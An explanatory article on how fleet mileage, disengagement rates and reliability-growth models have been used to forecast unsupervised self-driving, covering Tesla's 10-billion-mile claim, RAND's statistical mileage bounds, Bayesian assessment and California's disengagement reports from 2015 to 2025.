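# What fleet miles, disengagement rates and computing power predicted about self-driving and other automation

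## How growth curves were turned into forecasts of self-driving

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake, accelerate and watch the road in place of a human driver. For more than a decade, engineers, executives and journalists have tried to forecast when such cars would need no human supervision. Many took a quantity that was growing smoothly, such as the miles a company's cars had driven or the distance between human takeovers, and extended its curve to predict the date. Forecasters of general AI, meaning AI that could do most of the work people do, now reason in a similar way from the computing power used in training.

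A recent example comes from the electric carmaker Tesla, which sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The software follows a route through traffic while a human, who must watch the road throughout, supervises. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving takes "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" (reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*). He was replying to Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and the carmaker Rivian, who had argued that rivals could not catch up with Tesla through simulation and a little road testing. Tesla's customers had by then driven about 7 billion miles with the software on, and Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) projected that they would reach 10 billion around July.

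Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles on FSD in May. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD* put the total at 10.03 billion, 3.7 billion of them in cities, and customers still had to watch the road. In October Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a new date for unsupervised driving, the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that even that date applies only to owners who add their cars to a Tesla-managed taxi fleet, in the zones where the fleet already works. On December 3 Musk told shareholders that he was 99% confident the unsupervised system would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

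### The three links in a forecast

Call the quantity whose curve a forecaster extends the predictor. A forecast like Musk's then holds together only if three things are true, and each can fail separately:

- the growth link: the predictor keeps growing at its past rate;
- the capability link: the predictor determines what the system can do;
- the threshold link: the forecaster knows a value of the predictor that is enough for unsupervised operation.

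If x(t) is the predictor at time t and x* is the capability threshold, the forecast date is the t at which x(t) reaches x*. Past mileage data support the curve x(t), but they do not by themselves establish x* or show that capability depends on x at all. A forecaster who is 95% sure of the projected growth in miles, 60% sure that miles determine capability and, granting both, 30% sure of the threshold should be about 17% sure of the whole forecast.

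In mid-January 2026, CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) estimated from the previous few months' pace that Tesla's fleet might need another eight months to reach 10 billion FSD miles. The fleet reached that total in less than four months because its growth sped up. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that its daily distance rose from 14 million miles at the start of the year to about 29 million by late April.

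On a plain reading, the predicted link between 10 billion miles and unsupervised driving did badly, since Tesla reached the mileage but customers did not get unsupervised cars. Musk's defenders can fairly reply that Tesla still has to train on the data, test the result and fix the problems it finds, as Electrek pointed out in January. Seven months may not be long for that. But Musk's post didn't say how long this would take, so no delay could prove the threshold wrong.

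The capability link, the idea that more miles produce a better system, is harder to judge. The software did improve as the miles accumulated. Electrek, usually a harsh critic of Musk's dates, called it significantly better than a year earlier. The added miles could explain that improvement, but new software designs and better in-car computers could explain it equally well. A missed threshold doesn't settle the question either, because a forecaster can always keep the capability link by raising the threshold. Mileage is growing so quickly that this delays the forecast only briefly. At 29 million miles a day, moving the threshold from 10 billion to 20 billion miles adds less than a year. The capability link can be properly tested only when a forecaster states in advance how much the system should improve with each further billion miles.

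There is also evidence that driverless service doesn't require 10 billion miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and CleanTechnica noted that it got there on far fewer real miles, though it also used more than 20 billion miles of simulated driving. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars carry laser sensors, while Musk wants to rely on cameras alone. Waymo also serves only around a dozen US cities, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), while Musk is promising the whole world. The number of miles needed depends on what the car has to do and what equipment it has.

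### Levels, domains and kinds of miles

The usual grades of driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sets out six of them, from Level 0 to Level 5. Two matter most here. At Level 2 the software handles steering and speed together while a human supervises constantly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, gives the example of a freeway traffic jam, in which the car keeps its lane and its distance while the driver goes on watching. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback within set limits. The example in SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) is a local driverless taxi, whose passenger can fall asleep in the back. (At Level 3, in between, the car drives but a human must take over when prompted. Level 5 is Level 4 without limits of place or weather.)

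SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines these levels by the role that the design assigns to the human and to the system, regardless of what either actually does. Someone who ignores the road while cruise control holds the speed is still the driver. The levels don't measure quality, so a mediocre robotaxi can be Level 4 while an excellent driver-assistance system is Level 2.

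A system's operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions in which its developer designed it to work or a regulator permits it to work. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighborhood in good weather. A taxi that drives across town but not on the highway to the airport has a narrower domain than one that does both.

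Miles also come in two kinds. A car that drives a commuter to the office while the commuter watches, ready to grab the wheel, adds supervised miles. A robotaxi on its way to a pickup with nobody inside adds driverless miles, which are miles with no human in the vehicle able to take over. On a supervised mile the human may prevent a crash, so a good safety record reflects both the human and the software.

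Testers also count disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving during testing because the system failed or the test driver judged it unsafe. For example, a disengagement occurs if a test car fails to slow for a cyclist swerving around a parked van and the test driver brakes. A nervous test driver will disengage more often than a relaxed one in the same car.

Self-driving also has a long tail of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Most drivers will never encounter a given one of these, but a large fleet encounters some of them every day. Commenting on the chipmaker Nvidia's plans for self-driving, Musk said it is "easy to get to 99%" and then "super hard" to deal with the rest. *Update on Self-Driving Cars* (2023), a blog post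 on why the driverless cars expected in 2020 never came, rates the last 5% of capability about as hard as the first 95%. Engineers fix common problems first, so an early growth curve mostly reflects progress on the easy part.

### What "autonomous" is made of

Autonomous capability has three components: how rarely the system fails, how wide its operating domain is, and whether a human must stand by. Four services combine these components in different ways.

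| Service | How rarely it fails | Operating domain | Human standing by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD (Supervised), customers' cars, 2026 | One major collision per 5.3 million miles, with a human watching (Tesla's figure) | Nearly all roads in countries that have approved it | Always | Electrek |
| Tesla Robotaxi, 2026 | 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, to February | Small zones in six US metropolitan areas, largely off highways | Safety driver in the Bay Area | Electrek, Lambert |
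| Waymo, 2026 | 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers (Waymo's figure) | Around a dozen US cities | None in the car | Electrek, trend.at |
| Cruise (General Motors' robotaxi), 2023 | 54% fewer collisions than human drivers (Cruise's figure) | San Francisco | None in the car | *Update on Self-Driving Cars* |

The figures in the second column are not comparable enough to rank the services. Tesla counts only major collisions for its customers' cars, while the Austin figure covers every crash that Tesla reported to the US road-safety regulator. The customers were also there to catch mistakes.

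In the other columns, one component changes while another stays the same. During 2026 Tesla widened the domain of its supervised software to nine EU countries, but a driver must still supervise in all of them. Tesla says the car will drive "almost anywhere with your active supervision", as quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Cruise had already removed the human from the car when it widened its domain from nights only to days as well.

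Failures can also become rarer for years without the human's job changing, for reasons that may have little to do with engineering. Above Level 2, the manufacturer becomes legally responsible for what the car does, and *Update on Self-Driving Cars* suggests that many carmakers will stay at Level 2 until they are confident enough to accept that responsibility. Tesla's Bay Area taxis carry safety drivers because of California's rules, which Lambert attributes to Tesla's reluctance to give the state the data it would demand. A forecast based only on failure rates leaves out both liability and regulation.

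The change that matters most for forecasts is removing the human by limiting where the car can drive. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, runs only inside mapped zones, and Ehsan points out that its owner would have no fallback outside them. A company can therefore deliver "unsupervised" driving on almost any date if it can choose the streets. In 2016 Musk described a car that an owner could summon from "pretty much anywhere" and sleep in on the way. The "unsupervised" driving that Elluswamy offers for 2027 is much more limited.

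Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September 2026. At its spring pace, Tesla's supervised fleet drove that far in less than two hours. The driverless total grew about eightfold from the previous quarter, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Chinese report on Tesla's results. This growth is also tempting to extrapolate, but it is little evidence about driving on roads outside the robotaxis' zones.

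### The predictors and who relied on them

Forecasters have leaned on five predictors, which overlap more than their users tend to admit.

Musk's measure is fleet miles, which he has used for two purposes. In *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), he expected regulators worldwide to want something like 6 billion miles before approving self-driving cars, so the miles were proof of safety. In 2026 the figure was 10 billion, and the miles were material for the software to learn from. Critics describe the change as moving the goalposts, which is a little unfair, since the first number was about proving safety and the second about training. Old miles may still be useful for training, but they are weak proof of safety because an earlier version of the software drove them.

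Engineers at Google relied on disengagement rates. *Update on Self-Driving Cars* describes a visit to the company around 2015, when the staff were proud that they had stopped counting interventions per mile and started counting miles per intervention. This made full self-driving by 2020 seem plausible to the visitor. Musk has made a similar argument about Tesla, claiming "exponential" improvement. Tesla has never released its internal figures, so Fortune (2025) compared his claim with data that Tesla owners submit to a public tracking website.

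Companies with cars on the road, including Waymo and Cruise, prefer crash rates. Tesla estimates a US average by dividing the miles that all vehicles travel by the number of vehicles in crashes serious enough to need a tow truck, then compares its own cars with that average. Carscoops objects that crashes are more common on city streets, while FSD does most of its driving on highways. Tesla does publish separate highway and non-highway figures, but the government data are not split that way, so Tesla estimates the split from its own manually driven cars. Musk also set a threshold for this predictor, promising in 2016 to drop the "beta" label from Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assistance system, once it was about ten times safer than the average US vehicle.

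Musk's January post specified training data, and Beisel's argument about rivals also rests on them. Unlike a count of fleet miles, the value of training data depends on what the miles contain. A million miles of empty highway adds a million to the fleet total but very little data on rare hazards such as a mattress in the road. CleanTechnica asked whether the 10 billion miles include those from 2024, when the software failed constantly, whether they cover snow or low sun that blinds the cameras, and whether the figure depends on which sensors the car has. Musk answered none of these questions in his post.

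The last predictor is computing power, which takes two forms. One is the computer inside the car. Musk wrote in 2016 that all Teslas would eventually carry the hardware for full self-driving, but warned that refining the software would take much longer than installing the hardware. The other is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Tesla needs a lot of it to turn recorded miles into better software, and forecasters of general AI rely on it more than on any other predictor.

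## What the statistics of rare failures allow miles to show

In 2016 Musk wrote that regulators would want something like 6 billion miles, offering distance as proof of safety. The distance needed to prove a given level of safety depends on how rarely human drivers fail. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 of them. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million. A self-driving car could have a somewhat higher death rate and still drive for years without killing anyone.

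### Where 275 million miles comes from

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, calculated how many miles without a death would show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. Let F be the chance of a death on any one mile, and suppose that F is the same on every mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles in a row is R^n. To claim with confidence C that the car's rate is no worse than F, the testers need n to be large enough that a car with rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of such a clean run:

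C = 1 − R^n, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most F per mile takes n = ln(0.05)/ln(R) miles without a failure, where R = 1 − F. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(R) is almost exactly −F for very small F, n is about 3/F. For F = 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles.

A car exactly as deadly as the average human driver has a 37% chance of covering 92 million miles without a death, so a clean record of that length proves little. At 275 million miles, the chance is 5%. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves more generally that a test lasting only as long as the average gap between accidents cannot reliably distinguish an accident-prone car from one that never crashes.

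More common events also need fewer miles under the 3/F rule. Police reports record about 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so the rule requires 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. But a good record on crashes doesn't establish a good record on deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison of Google's first 1.3 million test miles with human driving. It suggested that Google's cars had fewer minor crashes, but they had driven too few miles to support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

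All three figures are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong during the test. If the cars do kill people at some rate λ, and the human rate is H, the miles needed to show that λ is lower are

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The two constants set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For a car 20% safer than humans, n is 11 billion miles. Because the gap H − λ is squared, smaller advantages take far more miles to prove, and a car 5% safer than humans would need 215 billion.

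Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars, a larger fleet than any they knew of, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a blog post from December 2025, cited the study to argue for other measures of safety. One reader replied that the mileage was laughably easy to reach.

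A large fleet can accumulate miles quickly. At the pace of April 2026, Tesla's customers cover 275 million miles in under ten days and 11 billion in a little over a year. But those miles are supervised. Tesla has nearly 2 million driverless miles, about half of what it would need to make a statistical case on injuries alone, even if none had occurred.

Testing before release also differs from judging a fleet already in service. A message that Les quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, compares the problem to certifying airliners. Regulators can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but at certification they have to decide whether a new type will be one of the rare bad ones. A company that wants to remove the human is in the same position. A large fleet helps only if its miles resemble the ones the car will drive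 alone. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* warns that a developer could easily pile up "low value" miles on empty roads.

### What prior confidence is worth in miles

Kalra and Paddock's formula leaves out everything engineers know about a car before road testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how many test miles that knowledge could save. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over the car's failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the test results.

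With few or no deaths in the data, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for little more than the probability θ that the car already meets its engineering goal, a failure rate of ε or lower. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then picks the prior consistent with θ that leaves the assessor least confident after seeing the data.

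For a clean record, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at the goal ε. It puts the remaining doubt just above p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest one to expose. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no worse than p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this equal to the desired confidence c and solving for n gives, for small rates,

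n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate, ε at one hundredth of it and c at 95%. An assessor who starts out 95% confident that the car meets the goal needs no miles, since prior belief already supports the claim. One who starts at 90% needs 69 million miles without a death, one who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

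If a car drives 200 million clean miles, this formula makes the confident assessor almost 99% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver, and the doubtful one 49% sure. Mileage alone therefore can't establish how safe a car is. It shows how much people should revise their initial estimates, and for events as rare as deaths, those estimates change slowly as the miles accumulate.

The strong prior also needs support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this support could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers could check such a system by conventional methods because it contains no machine learning. But being 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human is a very strong belief, and they say that the problem of justifying such priors is still unsolved.

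A death during the test greatly increases the miles this method requires. In one example, the assessor starts 90% confident, the fleet has one fatal crash, and the company wants to claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. The conservative method then requires 3.9 billion miles, against 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation with a prior that favors no particular rate. The difference arises because, after a death, the worst-case prior treats the good car as nearly perfect, and such a car should almost never kill anyone.

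### Proving reliability and gaining it

Both calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep changing theirs. Demonstrating reliability means measuring how often one version of the car fails, while improving reliability means making the next version fail less often. Engineers learn very little from an uneventful mile, though it adds to the evidence that the current version is reliable. They learn a lot from a failure, but once they fix its cause, the miles driven before the fix no longer measure the current version. Zhao and colleagues point out that a death in testing would require a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

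Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, show how little an ordinary mile contributes to training. Developers train a neural network by estimating, from a batch of examples, how to adjust it. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the examples carry useful information about safety and the rest average out to zero. Under an independence assumption, Liu and Feng prove that an estimate using every example has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that ignores the uninformative examples. If one example in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large.

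The obvious remedy is to train only on the rare events, which a large fleet is good at finding, but developers must first decide which events count. Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone are not enough, because the system also has to learn from near misses that it handled well. So the value of Tesla's 10 billion miles for training depends on how well its engineers pick out the useful moments, which can't be judged from the mileage.

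### The power law of reliability growth

Engineers were modelling how machines gain reliability long before self-driving cars. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report for the US Department of Defense, the field began in 1964 with J. T. Duane's observations of aircraft accessories in development. When Duane plotted the cumulative number of failures against cumulative test time, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. Later statisticians turned that pattern into a formula. If T is the total miles driven and N(T) the total failures so far, then

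N(T) = aT^b

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b is 1, failures keep arriving at the same rate and the machine isn't improving. If b is below 1, they arrive more and more slowly. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve, abT^(b−1), so the current distance between failures is

T^(1−b) / (ab)

This equals the average distance between failures so far, T/N, divided by b. *NHPP power law*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the distance stays at its last value when engineers stop making improvements.

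A hypothetical car has failed 100 times in its first million miles, and the goal is one failure per 2 million miles. If b = 0.5, then a = 0.1 and the car now goes 20,000 miles between failures. That distance must grow a hundredfold, and it grows as the square root of total miles T, so T must grow ten-thousandfold, to 10 billion miles. If b = 0.3, the car now goes about 33,000 miles between failures and the distance grows as T^0.7, so the car reaches the goal at about 350 million miles.

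| Fitted exponent b | Miles between failures after the first million | Total miles to reach the goal | Time for a fleet driving 1 million miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33,000 | 350 million | 1 year |
| 0.4 | 25,000 | 1.5 billion | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 10 billion | 27 years |
| 0.6 | 17,000 | 160 billion | 430 years |

The early records of these cars look much alike. Halfway through the first million miles, the car with b = 0.5 would have had about 71 of its 100 failures and the car with b = 0.3 about 81. With 100 failures, the standard error of a fitted b is about a tenth of its value. A forecaster who estimates 0.5 therefore can't rule out 0.4 or 0.6, and the mileage needed differs a hundredfold between those two. Even a fleet driving 29 million miles a day, Tesla's April pace, would need about 15 years if b were 0.6.

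Luck can mislead a forecaster too. NIST simulated 13 failures from a power law with b = 0.4. The ninth failure came at 3,427 units of simulated time, the tenth at 11,871, and the next only 107 units later. Someone watching during the gap before the tenth failure would probably have concluded that the machine had suddenly become much more reliable.

The National Research Council's panel considered growth models reasonable for planning how much testing to do and, with checks on their assumptions, for tracking progress. It did not support using them to predict when a system would reach a required reliability unless they had been thoroughly validated for that purpose, and it expected such validation to regularly show that they could not predict "past the very near future." The panel's evidence came from military hardware, but extending a self-driving system's curve to predict when it will be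 reliable enough is the same kind of forecast.

### Why a long tail slows growth

Once engineers have fixed the commonest faults, further progress depends on how many kinds of fault remain and how rare each one is.

In a set of slides, Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving safety, compared two hypothetical cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles and are each tested for a billion miles. One car has 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up every 100 million miles. Its engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The other car has 100,000 kinds, each turning up every 100 billion miles. Its engineers see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

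At the start, nobody could tell these cars apart by their failure rates. In the power law, the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise has a b of almost exactly 1 through the whole billion miles. A real car probably has a modest number of common faults and a great many rare ones. While engineers were fixing the common ones, its record would give a low b, and a forecaster who extended that curve would expect the car to reach the goal much sooner than it would.

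Koopman's example assumes that engineers have to see each kind of surprise before they can fix it, which is the weakest part of the argument. A car that has learned to avoid a mattress in the road may also avoid a sofa. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 blog post, accepts that generalizing from recorded driving to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but warns that a heavy tail of surprises could still defeat a simple process of driving, failing and fixing. If fixes generalize well, 100,000 kinds of surprise might behave like a few thousand. Mileage totals don't show how well fixes generalize, so that has to be tested by experiment.

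A car may also not need to handle every case by itself. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps a stuck car, the "unlikely hero" of the long tail, though he adds that the industry needs to get serious about how well it works. With such help, a company could take the human out of the car before the software can handle the whole tail, which a forecaster extending a failure curve would not predict.

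### New software and new cities

Growth models assume that only engineers' improvements to the machine change between one test and the next. The National Research Council gives the example of a system tested first in the cold and then in the heat. Engineers fix the faults that the cold exposes, but the machine may then fail more often in the heat, even though it has fewer faults. A growth curve therefore holds only for the conditions in which the machine was tested.

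The same thing can happen when a robotaxi company expands. Its fleet might go 20,000 miles between failures in a sunny city, and over a year its engineers might double that to 40,000. Meanwhile the company might open in a snowy city, where the cars go only 5,000 miles between failures. Once half the fleet's miles are in the snowy city, the combined figure drops to about 8,900, even though the cars have improved in the sunny one. A company could also raise its figure without improving the car, by moving its test miles from city streets to quiet highways.

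The power law describes smooth improvement, but real software updates arrive in steps, and some make things worse. The National Research Council notes that reliability can drop when developers add new functions, mainly if the new parts bring more failures than the recent fixes removed. Zhao and colleagues point out that a growth model cannot reflect the latest change until the next failure occurs. That wait is short for a car that fails every few hundred miles, but if cars fail only once every 2 million miles, a bad update could spread through a whole fleet while the fitted curve still showed steady progress.

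Statisticians have tried to account for failure rates that change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat a major new version, or a move to another country, as a change to a different failure rate, and ask the assessor to judge how the old and new rates are likely to be related. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, plan tests both for cars that stay the same and for cars that improve. Reliability growth models fitted to California's disengagement records can help plan road tests, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on those trends.

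### The march of nines

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that self-driving is a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is a constant amount of work." Any rider would notice a car improving from 90% to 99%, but the improvement from 99.9% to 99.99%, which takes the same amount of work, is hard to notice on any single trip.

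Karpathy recalled a perfect ride in a Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014, and thought afterward that the technology was very close. By RAND's formula, a 30-mile ride without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than about once every ten miles.

The march of nines is slow if it depends only on driving more miles. Under the power law, each nine multiplies the total miles required by 10^(1/(1−b)), which is 100 for b = 0.5 and about 27 for b = 0.3. Each nine can still take the same number of years if total miles grow exponentially. With b = 0.5, a fleet whose total doubles every year would gain a nine every six or seven years. Karpathy thought that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, which is much faster, but his team was also rewriting software and changing hardware, and he was estimating from memory ("I don't know what it is").

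Karpathy's rule is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, and any date drawn from it depends on which failures the forecaster counts. Suppose a car makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 500 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so the car needs three more nines to match them, or roughly five to eight years at Tesla's pace under Karpathy. Matching the human rate of deaths, one per 92 million miles, could take more than two further nines if every crash were fatal, and fewer if most were minor. Karpathy expects that AI agents that write important software will also have to improve one nine at a time.

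## Disengagement reports in California, 2014 to 2026

The disengagement reports that companies sent to California are the longest public record of self-driving failures. A 2012 state law allowed testing on public roads. From 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company testing there to report each year how far its cars drove themselves and how often they left autonomous mode for safety reasons. The last reports cover the year to November 2025.

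### What companies had to report

Companies counted their own autonomous miles and disengagements. By January 1 each year, they reported figures for the twelve months to the end of November, though a newcomer's first report could cover a longer period, according to the trade publication CollisionWeek. On the California DMV (2021) form, they listed each car's autonomous miles by month, its disengagements, and whether a driver was present each time. They also described where and why each disengagement happened.

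Companies didn't have to report every switch to manual driving. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* quotes a Waymo filing, according to which the DMV didn't want reports of "each common or routine disengagement." A company therefore had to report a takeover if the car was drifting toward a truck, but not if the driver wanted to park for lunch. Many takeovers fell between these cases, and the company decided which of them to count.

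Disengagement rates in the first reports varied widely. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* lists 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles for Google and 967 in 1,337 miles for Mercedes-Benz. Tesla reported no disengagements and did not state its mileage.

The reports also left out a lot of driving. Companies did not have to include simulation, private roads, other states or any system below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The Level 3 limit excluded Tesla's supervised software. Companies also did not have to report disengagements in service under a deployment permit, which allows a company to run cars commercially. As a company's commercial service grew, the reports covered a smaller share of its driving. In the year to November 2025,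 Waymo reported disengagements for 3.3 million test miles. Its commercial cars in California had driven 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) would have extended the reports to commercial service, but the governor vetoed it.

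Total test mileage is also hard to interpret. It fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cruise, which drove 2.6 million of the 2023 miles, had since lost its driverless permits.

### Waymo and Cruise, year by year

The table shows each company's reported miles per disengagement. Each year runs from December to November, except that the first also includes late 2014.

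| Year | Waymo: miles per disengagement | Cruise: miles per disengagement | What was changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | – | First reports, from Google's project, later renamed Waymo |
| 2016 | 5,128 | – | Cruise joins the testing program |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,214 | Waymo moves most of its fleet to Arizona |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | Waymo steps up testing in California again |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | Cruise's mileage nearly doubles |
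| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | Waymo's mileage falls by more than half |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | 41,700 | Waymo brings a new vehicle to San Francisco |
| 2022 | – | 95,900 | Waymo opens driverless service in San Francisco |
| 2023 | 17,311 | None in 583,624 supervised miles | Cruise loses its driverless permits in October |
| 2024 | below 19,234 | – | General Motors stops funding Cruise |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – | Last year of the reports |

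Published figures for Waymo's 2021 disengagement rate conflict. An article from The Verge, reposted by TechYes, gives 7,200 miles per disengagement, but its own totals of 2.3 million miles and 292 disengagements work out to about 7,900. *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), from the market-research firm IDTechEx, rounds the figure to 8,000.

Some of the highest figures for miles per disengagement are based on very few disengagements. AutoX had the best rate in 2021, when it drove 50,100 miles and reported one disengagement. IDTechEx remarked that a second would have halved its score. Zoox had the best rate in 2023, with 177,602 miles per disengagement based on four disengagements. Cruise's best year was 2022, when it reported nine in 863,111 miles, according to the chip designer EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*. Waymo's 2020 figure is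 based on only 21. If these occur at random, the underlying average could have been between about 20,000 and 48,000 miles per disengagement. Luck may therefore have contributed to Waymo's best year, but it cannot explain the fall in 2021, because that year's figure is based on 292 disengagements.

In the last reports, which cover 2025, Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement, about three times Waymo's figure, and the delivery-robot company Nuro drove 646. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* cites Nuro's figure as a reason to distrust Uber, which plans to run robotaxis with Nuro's software and is backing a ballot measure that Consumer Watchdog opposes. Nuro's figure was 2,044 miles the year before. The drop may have the same cause as Waymo's in 2021, since Nuro was also preparing for a new car, made by Lucid.

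### Models fitted to the reports

Three groups of statisticians fitted growth models to these data. Zhao and colleagues tried eight reliability growth models, including Duane's power law, on 51 months of Waymo's reports, up to late 2018. After each of 528 disengagements, each model predicted the median distance to the next one, which the car has an even chance of exceeding.

Zhao and colleagues tested each model by checking its earlier probabilities against what happened. If a model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within 2,000 miles, it should come within that distance in about 30% of such cases. Most of the models failed this test, some because they regularly overestimated the distance to the next disengagement and others because they underestimated it. Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated the models, correcting each for its own past bias, which brought the forecasts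 closer together. Four of the recalibrated models gave a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

That figure is a median, so it isn't directly comparable with the yearly averages. If disengagements occur at random at a steady rate, the average gap is about 1.44 times the median, or roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles here. Waymo's average for 2019, the first year after the data end, was 13,219 miles, so the forecast was slightly too low. Waymo's average was more than twice the forecast in 2020 and well below it in 2021, though Zhao and colleagues had only tried to predict the next disengagement. Because the early reports gave only monthly totals, Zhao and colleagues had to scatter the disengagements at random within each month. The gaps they used to check the models were therefore partly simulated, which weakens the check.

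From December 2017 companies reported the date of each disengagement. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used two years of these dated events, up to November 2019, from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They compared three standard formulas with a flexible curve whose shape was set by the data. Of the three formulas, the Gompertz, which assumes that a system will produce only a limited number of failures, fitted Waymo and Cruise best, and the Weibull fitted Pony AI best. Zoox's data showed a constant rate of disengagements. The flexible curve fitted better than any formula for every company except Zoox.

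Hong and colleagues estimated that by the end of the two years, Waymo and Cruise each had about 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles, or one every 20,000 miles. Waymo had started near 0.1 and Cruise near 0.2. Pony AI's estimated rate fell a hundredfold, from 10 to 0.1, but all its early events came from two cars that drove very few miles.

Hong and colleagues described the past and did not extend their curves. A forecaster who extended them using the published Gompertz parameters would have expected the following distances per disengagement.

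| Company and year | Extended Gompertz curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2020 | about 25,000 | 29,945 |
| Waymo, 2021 | about 55,000 | about 7,900 |
| Cruise, 2020 | about 38,000 | 28,520 |
| Cruise, 2021 | about 140,000 | 41,700 |
| Cruise, 2022 | about 550,000 | 95,900 |

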